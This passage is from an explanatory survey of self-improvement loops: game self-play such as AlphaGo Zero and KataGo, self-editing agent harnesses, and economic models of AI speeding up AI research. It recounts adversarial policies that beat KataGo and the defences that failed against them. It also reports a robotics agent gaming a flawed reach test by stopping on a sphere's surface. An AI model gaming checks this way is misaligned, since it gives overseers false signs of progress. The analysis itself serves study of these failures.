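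The search plays the same role here as a language model's judgement of its own answers, and the network remained much stronger with search than without it. After 40 days of training, it had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. The difference overstates how much the network could gain from another round, because the search had five seconds per move in this comparison but only 0.4 in training. Still, in language models that grade themselves, the equivalent gap often disappears within a few rounds. It probably lasts longer with search because the search uses the game's rules to work out exactly which position follows each move, whereas a model rereading its own solution may repeat its mistake.

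### What the training curves show

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, with networks of different sizes (a residual block is a small group of layers).

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 20 residual blocks | 40 residual blocks |
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Games against itself | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Test against an earlier program | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

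The first run overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. AlphaGo Master, a later version that used human data, had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Silver and colleagues reported smooth progress, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier work had led researchers to expect. The second run had both a larger network and more time, so it is unclear from the two runs which of these raised its strength.

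AlphaZero applied the same design to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it reached a superhuman level in all three within 24 hours. Although the loop was general, each network it trained was specialized to one game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

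### Network size and compute

To find out what determines the height of a plateau, researchers need many runs and, ideally, a known ceiling. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board, which can be any size. The ceiling is known on boards up to 9×9 because the program MoHex plays them perfectly. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each.

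Each run followed an S-shaped curve that started at random play, rose steeply and then flattened. The best result across all runs, however, rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute until it reached perfect play. A single run could therefore level off well before the method reached its limit.

Each doubling of compute adds about 150 Elo points, so Hex agents behave like the divided loop, in which equal gains require ever more effort. Unlike in that loop, perfect play sets a ceiling. Jones compares this to a toy game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time, which is close to what he measured. However, the toy game would give 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 500, and Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

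Each step up in board size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones's program needed just under three hours on one graphics card to come close to perfect play on a 9×9 board. If the trend continued, a 13×13 board would take 2,401 times as much compute, or about ten months on the same card.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained agents on the board games Connect Four and Pentago until the agents stopped improving. The Elo rating at which they plateaued rose with the logarithm of the number of weights in the network. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that such a relationship lets a developer predict which network size will perform best on a given budget.

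KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in the style of AlphaZero, has run for much longer. Its public training run began in November 2020, and by autumn 2026 volunteers had contributed about 106 million training games. The developers moved to a larger network in 2022, a new design in 2023, a larger version of that design in 2024 and transformers (the type of network behind language models) in August 2026. The developers describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than every earlier model. The loop has therefore kept improving for almost six years, but because people redesigned the network during that time, this isn't evidence that a fixed loop would have done the same.

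Other mature programs improve more slowly. The 2026 version of Katagomo, which plays the five-in-a-row game gomoku, is about 200 Elo points stronger than the 2021 version, according to Gomocup (2026), an annual gomoku program tournament. The self-play loop could be near its limit, or the game could leave little room for stronger play.

### When each version beats the last

A rating based on games against earlier versions can rise without any improvement in play. Suppose every version of a rock-paper-scissors program plays a favourite move 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent of the time. Version 1 favours rock. Each later version is trained against the one before, so version 2 favours paper, version 3 favours scissors, and version 4 favours rock again.

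Version 2 beats version 1 in 66 per cent of games, loses 17 per cent and draws 17 per cent. With draws counted as half a win, it scores 74.5 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 186 Elo points. Each later version gets the same results against the one before it.

| Version | Favourite move | Score against previous version | Rating from those games alone | Score against a random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
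| 1 | Rock | – | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | Paper | 74.5% | 186 | 50% |
| 3 | Scissors | 74.5% | 372 | 50% |
| 4 | Rock | 74.5% | 559 | 50% |
| 31 | Rock | 74.5% | 5,587 | 50% |

Version 31 plays exactly like version 1, even though its rating is more than 5,500 points higher. A match between the two would reveal the rating error, because they would score evenly. Ratings fitted to games among all the versions would also be equal for the two, but they would not show that each version reliably beats one of the others.

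*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows that ordinary self-play can fail because it assumes that a version that beats its predecessor also beats the versions before that. This holds in a transitive game, where players can be ranked from weakest to strongest, but not in a purely cyclic game, where wins against some opponents come with equal losses against others. In the paper's "disc game", players are points on a disc, and each beats the opponents up to half a turn clockwise from it. A program trained to beat its latest version therefore moves anticlockwise round the disc forever.

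Most games have both differences in skill and cycles of strategies that beat one another. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that self-play provably converges on an unbeatable strategy in two-player games where both sides see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss. With hidden information, as in poker, self-play can cycle and remain easy to exploit. The theorem covers Go in principle, but a practical program can visit only a tiny fraction of its roughly $10^{172}$ positions.

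### A league of opponents

The usual remedy is to train against a population of players instead of only the latest version. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a "meta-game" in which each move is the choice of a trained player. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a program that picks one of its first three versions at random before every game is unpredictable, so no opponent can score more than 50 per cent against it. An opponent could exploit any of the three versions used alone, so the developers would have to keep all of them.

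AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, used a league of this kind. StarCraft players can't see the whole map, and many strategies beat some opponents and lose to others. The main agents trained against current and past members of the league, with extra games against those they struggled to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter could succeed with a single trick that would fail against most players, and the main agents then had to learn to counter it.

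A league helps only against strategies that some member discovers, and it takes more compute than simple self-play. The KataGo project uses a simpler safeguard for its ratings, basing them on games among a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. It warns that the ratings might still be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another.

### An opponent KataGo had never met

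The larger problem was a style of play that none of KataGo's networks used. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it started to win.

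The first attacker trained on 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo's network playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, while the scoring rules still favoured the attacker. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against KataGo with that rule in place, using about 14 per cent as much compute as KataGo's own training. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. The table shows the attacker's results at different levels of search, measured in visits (positions evaluated per move).

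| KataGo's search | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None, with passing rule | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits, with passing rule | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. In the games it lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent until shortly before the attacker captured the ring, often until one move before. The attacker was a poor player, and the results form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals and amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues point out that this cycle contradicts an earlier argument that games like Go become more transitive as players improve.

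Other networks shared the weakness. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. With no further training, the attacking program won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

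This is overfitting to the loop's own opponents. The verifier identified the correct winner of every self-play game, but neither copy of KataGo had an incentive to aim for these rings, so the network's misjudgement of them went largely uncorrected. The overfitting was narrow. KataGo's gains carried over to games against professionals and other programs, and in several years of heavy public use nobody seems to have exploited the flaw, which researchers found by training an opponent for that purpose.

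### Patches and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of training games in positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a patched network that used only 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the attack.

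In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this patch after more training and tried two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness.

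| Defence | Attacker | Search by defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions (December 2023) | New trick involving a "gift" of two stones | 512 visits | 91% |
| Training from ring positions (May 2024) | New ring attack | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 visits | 81% |
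| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same separately trained attacker | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The nine-round experiment separates cycling from overfitting. With at least 16 visits, each new defender typically beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, so the defenders weren't cycling. But they failed against new kinds of ring, which to a person differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to defend against. The network had overfitted to the rings it trained on instead of learning a general defense.

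The defence did make KataGo harder to beat. A separately trained attacker won 4 per cent of games against the defended version at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had won 97 per cent against the undefended one. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so finding them more efficiently might allow many more rounds.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because playing only copies of itself does little to make a program explore unusual positions. This remains a hypothesis, since they inferred it from ruling out the convolutional network as the cause and didn't train a strong Go program by another method for comparison. Their transformer's losses also suggest that KataGo's move to transformers in 2026 won't remove the weakness by itself.

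Two papers found related problems in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) compared agents for a card game and found that some closely matched agents were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. Each agent faced only one such opponent, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) let an adversary remove some of an agent's available actions in small poker games and other environments. Agents trained by self-play were brittle, and further training didn't restore their performance. This is weaker evidence of overfitting to opponents, since removing actions also changes the game.

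### What carries over to other tasks

Formal mathematics has an exact verifier, as Go does, but programming has only a partial one. Winning is the player's only goal in Go, whereas a program that passes its tests may still be slow, insecure or useless for the job, so the same loop can optimise the wrong thing.

Fresh problems are harder to reproduce outside games. A Go program generates new, legitimate Go problems just by playing, whereas a theorem prover needs a conjecturer, whose statements may be clumsy or pointless. Even in Go, self-play generates problems only for the conditions the program trains under. KataGo's official networks start to play nonsensically on boards with sides of more than 30 points, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, and a volunteer trained a separate network for months to handle those boards.

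Self-play provides an opponent that improves with the player, but this advantage carries over only to zero-sum tasks. Two copies of a Go program are always evenly matched, so their games stay challenging without anyone setting the difficulty. Theorems don't get harder as a prover improves, so a conjecturer has to propose harder ones.

Fast, exact lookahead may be the feature of board games that other tasks lack most. AlphaGo Zero could explore 1,600 continuations in under half a second because it could compute the result of every move from the rules. A system choosing a chemistry experiment or a new training method usually has to try it to learn the result, or predict the result with a model that may be wrong.

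Games satisfy Schaul's conditions of informative feedback and sufficient capacity unusually well, but KataGo lacked broad coverage of experience. Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness will be even harder in open-ended tasks. That doesn't follow for every task, because most problems have no opponent searching for the solver's worst weakness. However, when a learned judge is used inside a training loop, the model it grades is such an opponent.

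## Agents that rewrite their own code, prompts and training pipelines

In most harness loops, a language model reads records of an agent's failures and proposes a change to its code, prompts, tools or memory. The loop then runs the edited agent on a few dozen benchmark tasks and keeps the version that scores best. Other loops edit the data or recipe of a training pipeline in the same way. STOP applies this design to a program that improves other programs, AIDE² to research agents and MetaRSI to training pipelines.

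Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, describe a selection rule that most harness loops share:

$$\hat S(H_{t+1}) = \max\big(\hat S(H_t),\ \hat S(E_1),\ \dots,\ \hat S(E_m)\big)$$

Here $H_t$ is the current harness, $E_1$ to $E_m$ are the edited versions, $H_{t+1}$ is the version the loop keeps, and $\hat S$ is the score measured on the loop's tasks. The loop always includes the current harness among the candidates, so the recorded score can't fall from round to round, though true performance can. The tasks also stay the same, whereas new positions arise in every game a Go program plays.

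These loops stall for four main reasons: the agent runs out of useful changes to propose, its edits help only on the tasks used in the loop, the test measures the wrong thing, or the underlying model can't do any better. Several can affect the same loop.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical coding agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, tests each rewrite instead.

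It starts with one agent, a frozen language model with simple tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the record of a task it failed and edits its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the result as a growing tree of agents that explores many paths in parallel. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an earlier system, SICA, which always has the best agent so far make the next edit.

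After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20 per cent for the original. Zhang and colleagues also tested two variants of the loop, one in which the original agent wrote every edit and one without an archive, so that each agent descended from the one before. Both levelled off at lower scores. The archive probably helps because some useful changes lower the score at first and raise it only after further edits.

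The fixed-improver run is weaker evidence of recursion than it seems. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues point out that the two runs are soon editing different agents. The comparison therefore shows that letting the improver change helped over a whole run, but it isn't a swap test. The 50 per cent is also a development score, because the loop used those tasks to choose parents.

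An agent's own score can be a poor predictor of its descendants' scores. Suppose agent A solves 60 per cent of its tasks but its descendants solve 30 per cent, while agent B solves 50 per cent and its descendants 60 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor, pools the results of each agent and its descendants, so it would usually choose to edit B.

### AlphaEvolve and automated training research

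Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) edits programs that solve a particular problem. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs. Gemini models then propose edits, and a database keeps high-scoring and varied programs for later proposals to build on. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969.

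Overfitting is much less of a danger for the matrix method than for a coding agent. The method is the finished product, and anyone can check that it works for every matrix it is meant to handle, so nothing has to carry over to other tasks. A coding agent has to work on bugs that nobody has reported yet.

AlphaEvolve also contributed to a research loop by speeding up a piece of code that Google uses to train Gemini. The code ran 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive reductions of that size.

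*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automated more of the training process. GPT-5.4 had ten hours and one graphics card to improve a small model's score on a given benchmark. It planned an experiment, prepared data, trained the model, evaluated it and recorded the outcome before planning the next one. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 tools and written procedures for each stage, then removed them one group at a time. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on seven benchmarks.

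| Version | Training attempts evaluated | Improvements kept | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 111 | 7 | 32.6 |
| Without data tools | 95 | 4 | 29.1 |
| Without training tools | 58 | 7 | 20.2 |
| Without evaluation tools | 70 | 4 | 24.0 |
| Without logging and planning | 30 | 2 | 24.1 |
| Ordinary command line only | 86 | 5 | 26.7 |

With all the tools, the system kept seven of its attempts, about 6 per cent, or an average of one improvement per benchmark. The number kept is a poor measure of how much the model improved, because the version without training tools also kept seven but scored 12.4 points lower.

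GPT-5.4 stays the same in this loop while a much smaller model improves, so the loop isn't recursive. The agent also ran each benchmark's real evaluation after every attempt and read a sample of the questions and answers, which makes its results development scores. Even with this access, the full system averaged only 26.9 across four small models, while the versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions averaged 51.1. Ten hours is too short to show whether the loop would have caught up.

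### Edits that fit only the loop's tasks

Xia and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting in harness loops. The language model, Claude Opus 4.8, stayed frozen while the loop edited the harness, meaning everything around the model. Without safeguards, the loop scored 92.8 on its own tasks, the highest of any version tested. Chen and colleagues report that its average on outside benchmarks was 40.3, within a point of the original harness's average. Nearly all of the apparent progress was therefore specific to the loop's own tasks.

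The safeguards restrict which edits the loop can propose and which it can keep. Early edits may combine several changes, but later ones may combine fewer, so it becomes clearer which change helped. A critic, also Claude Opus 4.8, rejects any edit that mentions particular tasks or answers. The loop estimates how much the score varies when nothing changes, and a new version can't score below the best so far by more than that amount. An edit that uses more computation must also raise the score, and the loop marks for deletion any parts that have stopped helping.

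With these rules, the harness gained 1 to 6 points on the tasks in the loop, depending on the field, and roughly 2 to 5 points on each of five outside benchmarks. On legal work, it gained 1.1 points on the 120 tasks in the loop and 2.3 on 40 similar held-out tasks. This is good evidence that harness edits can carry over to tasks outside the loop, though the gains are modest. The model that proposes the edits stays fixed, so the experiment doesn't test whether the improver gets better.

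In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to get more general edits by giving the agent better evidence. The Darwin and Huxley machines base each edit on one failed attempt. The Mendel machine can also compare an agent's attempts at two tasks to find a shared weakness, or compare two agents from different branches on the same task. The Huxley and Mendel machines each evolved an agent around the same Qwen3.6 model, with 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. The development tasks came from Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, and the outside tests were two harder variants of SWE-bench.

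| Test | Original agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot tasks in the loop | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Mendel machine gained 42.4 points on tests inside the loop and an average of 11.7 on tests outside it. Overfitting may not explain the whole difference, because a general improvement may be worth fewer points on harder tasks. The Huxley machine's result is more worrying, since it gained 27.1 points inside the loop and lost 0.9 outside. The outside tests look small, and their percentages are consistent with 60 tasks each. If so, the Mendel machine's 10-point gain on SWE-bench Pro comes from six more solved tasks, and the Huxley machine's loss comes from two. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs.

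They also ran a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in the evolved harness, and it solved 218 of Polyglot's 225 tasks. Only 60 of those tasks were in the loop, so it solved at least 158 of the other 165. The harness clearly works on unfamiliar Polyglot tasks, but without a score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the original harness, we can't tell how much the evolution helped.

A-Evolve-Training is the most complete example of overfitting. Its loop included a public leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues report that its development metric reached record highs while the external target did not improve. Its developers don't present it as recursive self-improvement.

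Among 114 studies of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues found 24 in which gains during development carried over only partly or not at all. In 11 of these, the inside and outside scores for the same systems conflicted, for example because one rose while the other stayed flat. In seven, outside gains later reversed or didn't recur in another run. The true share could be higher, because most of the studies didn't report both scores in a form that would reveal a conflict. But some of the 24 cases concern baselines or discarded versions, so 24 out of 114 isn't a failure rate for the proposed methods.

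### Proposals that run out

*CoEvoBench* (2026) tested AI agents that improve other agents by editing those agents' harnesses and retraining their models. In most runs, the first candidate version achieved most of the gain. In the runs the paper plots, only two candidates beat the previous best over the long stretch that followed. *CoEvoBench* concludes that the agents making the changes can improve a system once, but struggle to use feedback from the improved system to improve it again.

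More rounds can also make the result worse. Chen and colleagues report that in RSIBench-Data, a benchmark for agents that choose training data, 78 per cent of searches that continued past their best score ended on a lower one. Keeping the best version would avoid that loss but wouldn't produce new ideas.

*ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the slowdown round by round in a loop that trains a model to interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A program alters real recordings, for instance by lengthening one interval in the heartbeat, remeasures them to confirm the change, and then writes questions about them. In each round, the loop diagnoses the model's errors on 3,000 feedback questions and trains three candidates, each on 10,000 new questions with a different emphasis. It keeps the candidate that does best on a separate selection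 set.

| Round | Errors on feedback questions | Selection score | Average of seven outside benchmarks | Outside gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 39.6% | – | 30.15 | – |
| 1 | 32.8% | 42.66 | 43.22 | 13.07 |
| 2 | 26.8% | 45.08 | 46.23 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 21.3% | 46.03 | 46.61 | 0.38 |

Progress on the feedback questions hardly seemed to slow, with errors falling by 6.9, 6.0 and 5.4 points in successive rounds. Gains on the seven outside benchmarks shrank much faster. In round three, scores fell on four of them, and the average gain of 0.38 points was well below the 1.4-point standard deviation that Wang and colleagues reported for round one.

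The selection score was a better warning sign, because its gain fell from 2.42 points in round two to 0.95 in round three. The winning candidate in round three was only 0.13 points ahead of the runner-up, so the choice between these kinds of training data no longer mattered much. This looks more like a method running out of useful material than severe overfitting, although the model was also adapting to the feedback questions. The loop was still helping on two other test sets, where scores kept rising in round three, by 4 points on one of them.

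Wang and colleagues also checked whether the second round worked merely because the model saw more data. Training the round-one model on 10,000 ordinary questions raised the outside average by 0.93 points, while training it on the same number of questions built with feedback raised it by 3.01, so targeting helped. The loop could still run short of useful targets, since the edits cover a limited set of heartbeat features.

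DataFoundry edits the pipeline that turns documents into training examples (*DataFoundry*, 2026). In a sample of 100 financial questions, it found 84 that referred to missing material, such as "the provided text", and revised the pipeline to make questions self-contained. Chen and colleagues report that the loop did best after two rounds and that a third round lowered its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3. The cause is unclear, but there may have been fewer obvious defects left to fix, and later revisions may have damaged parts that already worked.

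### Tests that reward the wrong thing

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a loop that ran for 123 rounds over several weeks. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a simulated fridge. One AI agent wrote the robot's task program, another improved its skills, and a third found and installed outside models for functions such as recognising objects. People could repair the tests and the memory but could not write the robot's code. Each code change had to fix a recorded failure and then do well in new scenes, including scenes from a task the agent never saw.

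Changes kept passing, but the robot never completed the fridge task, partly because of a flawed test. The test counted an object as reached if the robot was inside a sphere around it, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. Later, the robot sometimes completed an easier task at a sink, mostly because an object it dropped happened to fall in.

A more accurate test of each step would not have been enough, because the task has about 15 steps. If $p_j$ is the chance of completing step $j$ after all the earlier ones, the chance of completing the task is

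$$S = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}$$

A change that raises the chance of a successful grasp from 50 to 90 per cent should pass its test, but $S$ is still zero if the robot never finds the top shelf. Early failures also limit learning about later steps. If each of the first three steps succeeds half the time, only one attempt in eight reaches the fourth. Almost all the accepted changes were to perception, which comes first.

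The top shelf posed a different kind of problem because the robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was the top one. The agent tried to compensate with geometric rules, and the code grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts to fix two recorded failures, the agent fixed the same one every time and never fixed the other. This overfitting resulted from a missing capability. The third agent eventually installed models that might have supplied it, but the robot's program never called them.

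Wang argues that an improvement counts only if the agent receives a correct description of the failure, can change whatever is causing it, and has a test that can detect the benefit. The loop worked when all three conditions held. Once the test showed that the condiments were out of view, the agent requested a model for choosing where to look, fixed a bug in the planner and built a working search skill by round 16. The report covers one long run without a control, so it can't show how much each fault contributed. People also had to repair the tests or surrounding machinery about twice for every accepted skill change.

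### Prompts that change without improving

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, used no benchmark. Each of six language models started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The model drafted a new prompt, tried it in test conversations of its own design, and either adopted it or declared itself finished. Stroganov ran each model nine times, three times with the goal of creating a better version of itself, three with the goal of creating a happier version, and three with no assigned goal. Runs normally ended after 20 rounds if the model hadn't already stopped.

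To test whether the changes helped, Stroganov took questions from the runs with the improvement goal and had the model answer them under the old and the new prompt. The same model, using the old prompt, judged the answers without being told which prompt had produced which answer. Stroganov counted a preference only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Model | Runs that stopped, out of 9 | Average final round | Drafts rejected | New prompt better / worse / no clear difference |
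|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3.0 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 12.6 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 13.7 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 17.7 | 44% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 18.0 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

GPT-4o was the clearest case of change without improvement. Stroganov let one run continue for 101 rounds, and it still didn't stop. Typically about 30 per cent of the distinct words in each prompt were new, though the length stayed roughly constant. In round 50, for example, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering" within the same eight-part outline, and the model called the revision a "remarkable evolution". None of the 20 comparisons showed a reliable difference in the answers.

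Grok-4 mostly added single phrases, such as "health literacy", to an otherwise stable list. GPT-5.1's prompts grew longer, and its answers under the new prompts lost more often than they won because they were wordier and less concrete. The two Claude models ran 14 to 18 test conversations per round, compared with fewer than three for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. More testing may help a model recognise that a draft doesn't help, but six models are too few to separate the effect of testing from other differences between the models.

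The instructions also affected whether the models stopped. They stopped in 15 of 18 runs with no assigned goal, but in only 7 of 18 when the goal was improvement. Grok-4 stopped in none of its improvement runs and in all six of its other runs, so it can't have kept going simply because it was still finding improvements.

Stopping early doesn't show that a model has reached its best prompt either. Most of the Claude models' wins came from the first change, and their six later changes had mixed results, so they probably lost little by stopping. But the judges were the same models that wrote the prompts, and there were only 76 comparisons. The study gives much better evidence that endless revision can fail to improve a prompt than that a particular stopping point was right.

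### A base model that stays the same

A harness can help a frozen model use its abilities, but some tasks may be beyond the model whatever the harness does. Liu and colleagues' simulation of harness evolution leaves out this limit. It treats a harness as $L$ features, $d$ of which are wrong, and assumes that a task depends on $k$ of them chosen at random. The chance of success is

$$\left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k$$

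If a harness has 100 features and each task depends on five of them, success rises from 33 per cent with 20 wrong features to 59 per cent with ten and 100 per cent with none. Each repair raises success by more than the one before. If the model could solve at most 80 per cent of the tasks in any harness, success would level off at 80 per cent, even if the loop kept finding good edits.

Changing the model while keeping the harness can reveal whether the original model had reached its limit. Liu and colleagues evolved a harness on SWE-bench with Qwen3.6, raising the score from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent. On the same tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.0 per cent with the original harness and 75.0 per cent with the evolved one. The larger gain shows that the edits also work with another model, but it doesn't show that Qwen3.6 had reached its limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have been a poor match for the original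 harness, leaving more to repair. The test also reused the tasks on which the harness was evolved, so it can't rule out overfitting to them.

In the robotics loop, Wang replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with the newer GPT-6 Astra after round 75. The fridge task still failed in every remaining round, which suggests that coding ability was not the main obstacle. However, Wang also lowered the reasoning effort from its maximum to low and later raised it to medium, so the switch did not test the change of model alone. The robot's vision models were a separate limit, because a better coding model can't make them understand "top" by adding more rules around them.

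Training the model along with the harness can sometimes restart progress in a stalled loop. Both late improvements in *CoEvoBench* came from runs in which the AI researcher revised the harness and then retrained the model to use it.

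## Economic models of AI improving AI research

AutoTrainess improved one small model at a time. A research loop includes everything an AI company does to build its next model, and nobody can rerun it 15 times from the same starting point. Economists therefore study AI research much as they study research on crops or computer chips. They estimate how much progress a given amount of research effort produced in the past, then calculate what would happen if AI supplied the effort.

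### The growth equation

Most of these models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is capability, $R$ is research effort and $k$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the growth rate of $A$. Economists usually measure $A$ as algorithmic efficiency, so when $A$ doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model to a given standard.

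The exponent $\lambda$ measures the returns to effort. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling effort raises the growth rate by 52 per cent. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.8, each doubling of $A$ cuts the growth rate by 43 per cent if effort stays constant.

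Progress can then stay steady only if effort keeps growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) points out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep improving at a stable rate. When $A$ grows at a constant rate, it doubles $\lambda/\beta$ times for every doubling of effort. This ratio is the return to research.

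### When AI supplies the effort

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. $R$ therefore grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling of $A$ then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller.

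Each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last when $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.8$, and about 0.81 times as long when $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.6$. The table shows the total time in months if the first doubling takes six.

| Doublings completed | $\lambda = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.8$ | $\lambda = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 40.3 | 20.7 |
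| 10 | 121 | 28.0 |
| 20 | 605 | 31.5 |
| Infinitely many | never | 32.0 |

In the second case, the doubling times add up to about 5.3 times the first, so the equation gives infinite capability after 32 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Such an equation can still describe most of the growth well and fail only near the end, when a physical or practical limit takes over. The time needed to train and test a model is an obvious candidate, because the 20th doubling in the table would take three and a half days.

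In the first case, progress slows but never stops. In the long run, $A$ grows as the fifth power of time, so doubling the time elapsed multiplies it by about 32. Automation could still matter in a slowing loop, because it could bring a burst of very fast progress. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by 100, then with $\lambda = 0.6$ progress would become 16 times faster, and efficiency would have to double about 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace returned to its earlier level.

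In both cases, the number of AI researchers grows, but they never get smarter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this kind of model as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on building more intelligent successors. The bound holds only if there are enough chips to keep all those researchers productive.

### Losses, delays and a finite frontier

The reproduction number in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* generalises the comparison of $\lambda$ with $\beta$:

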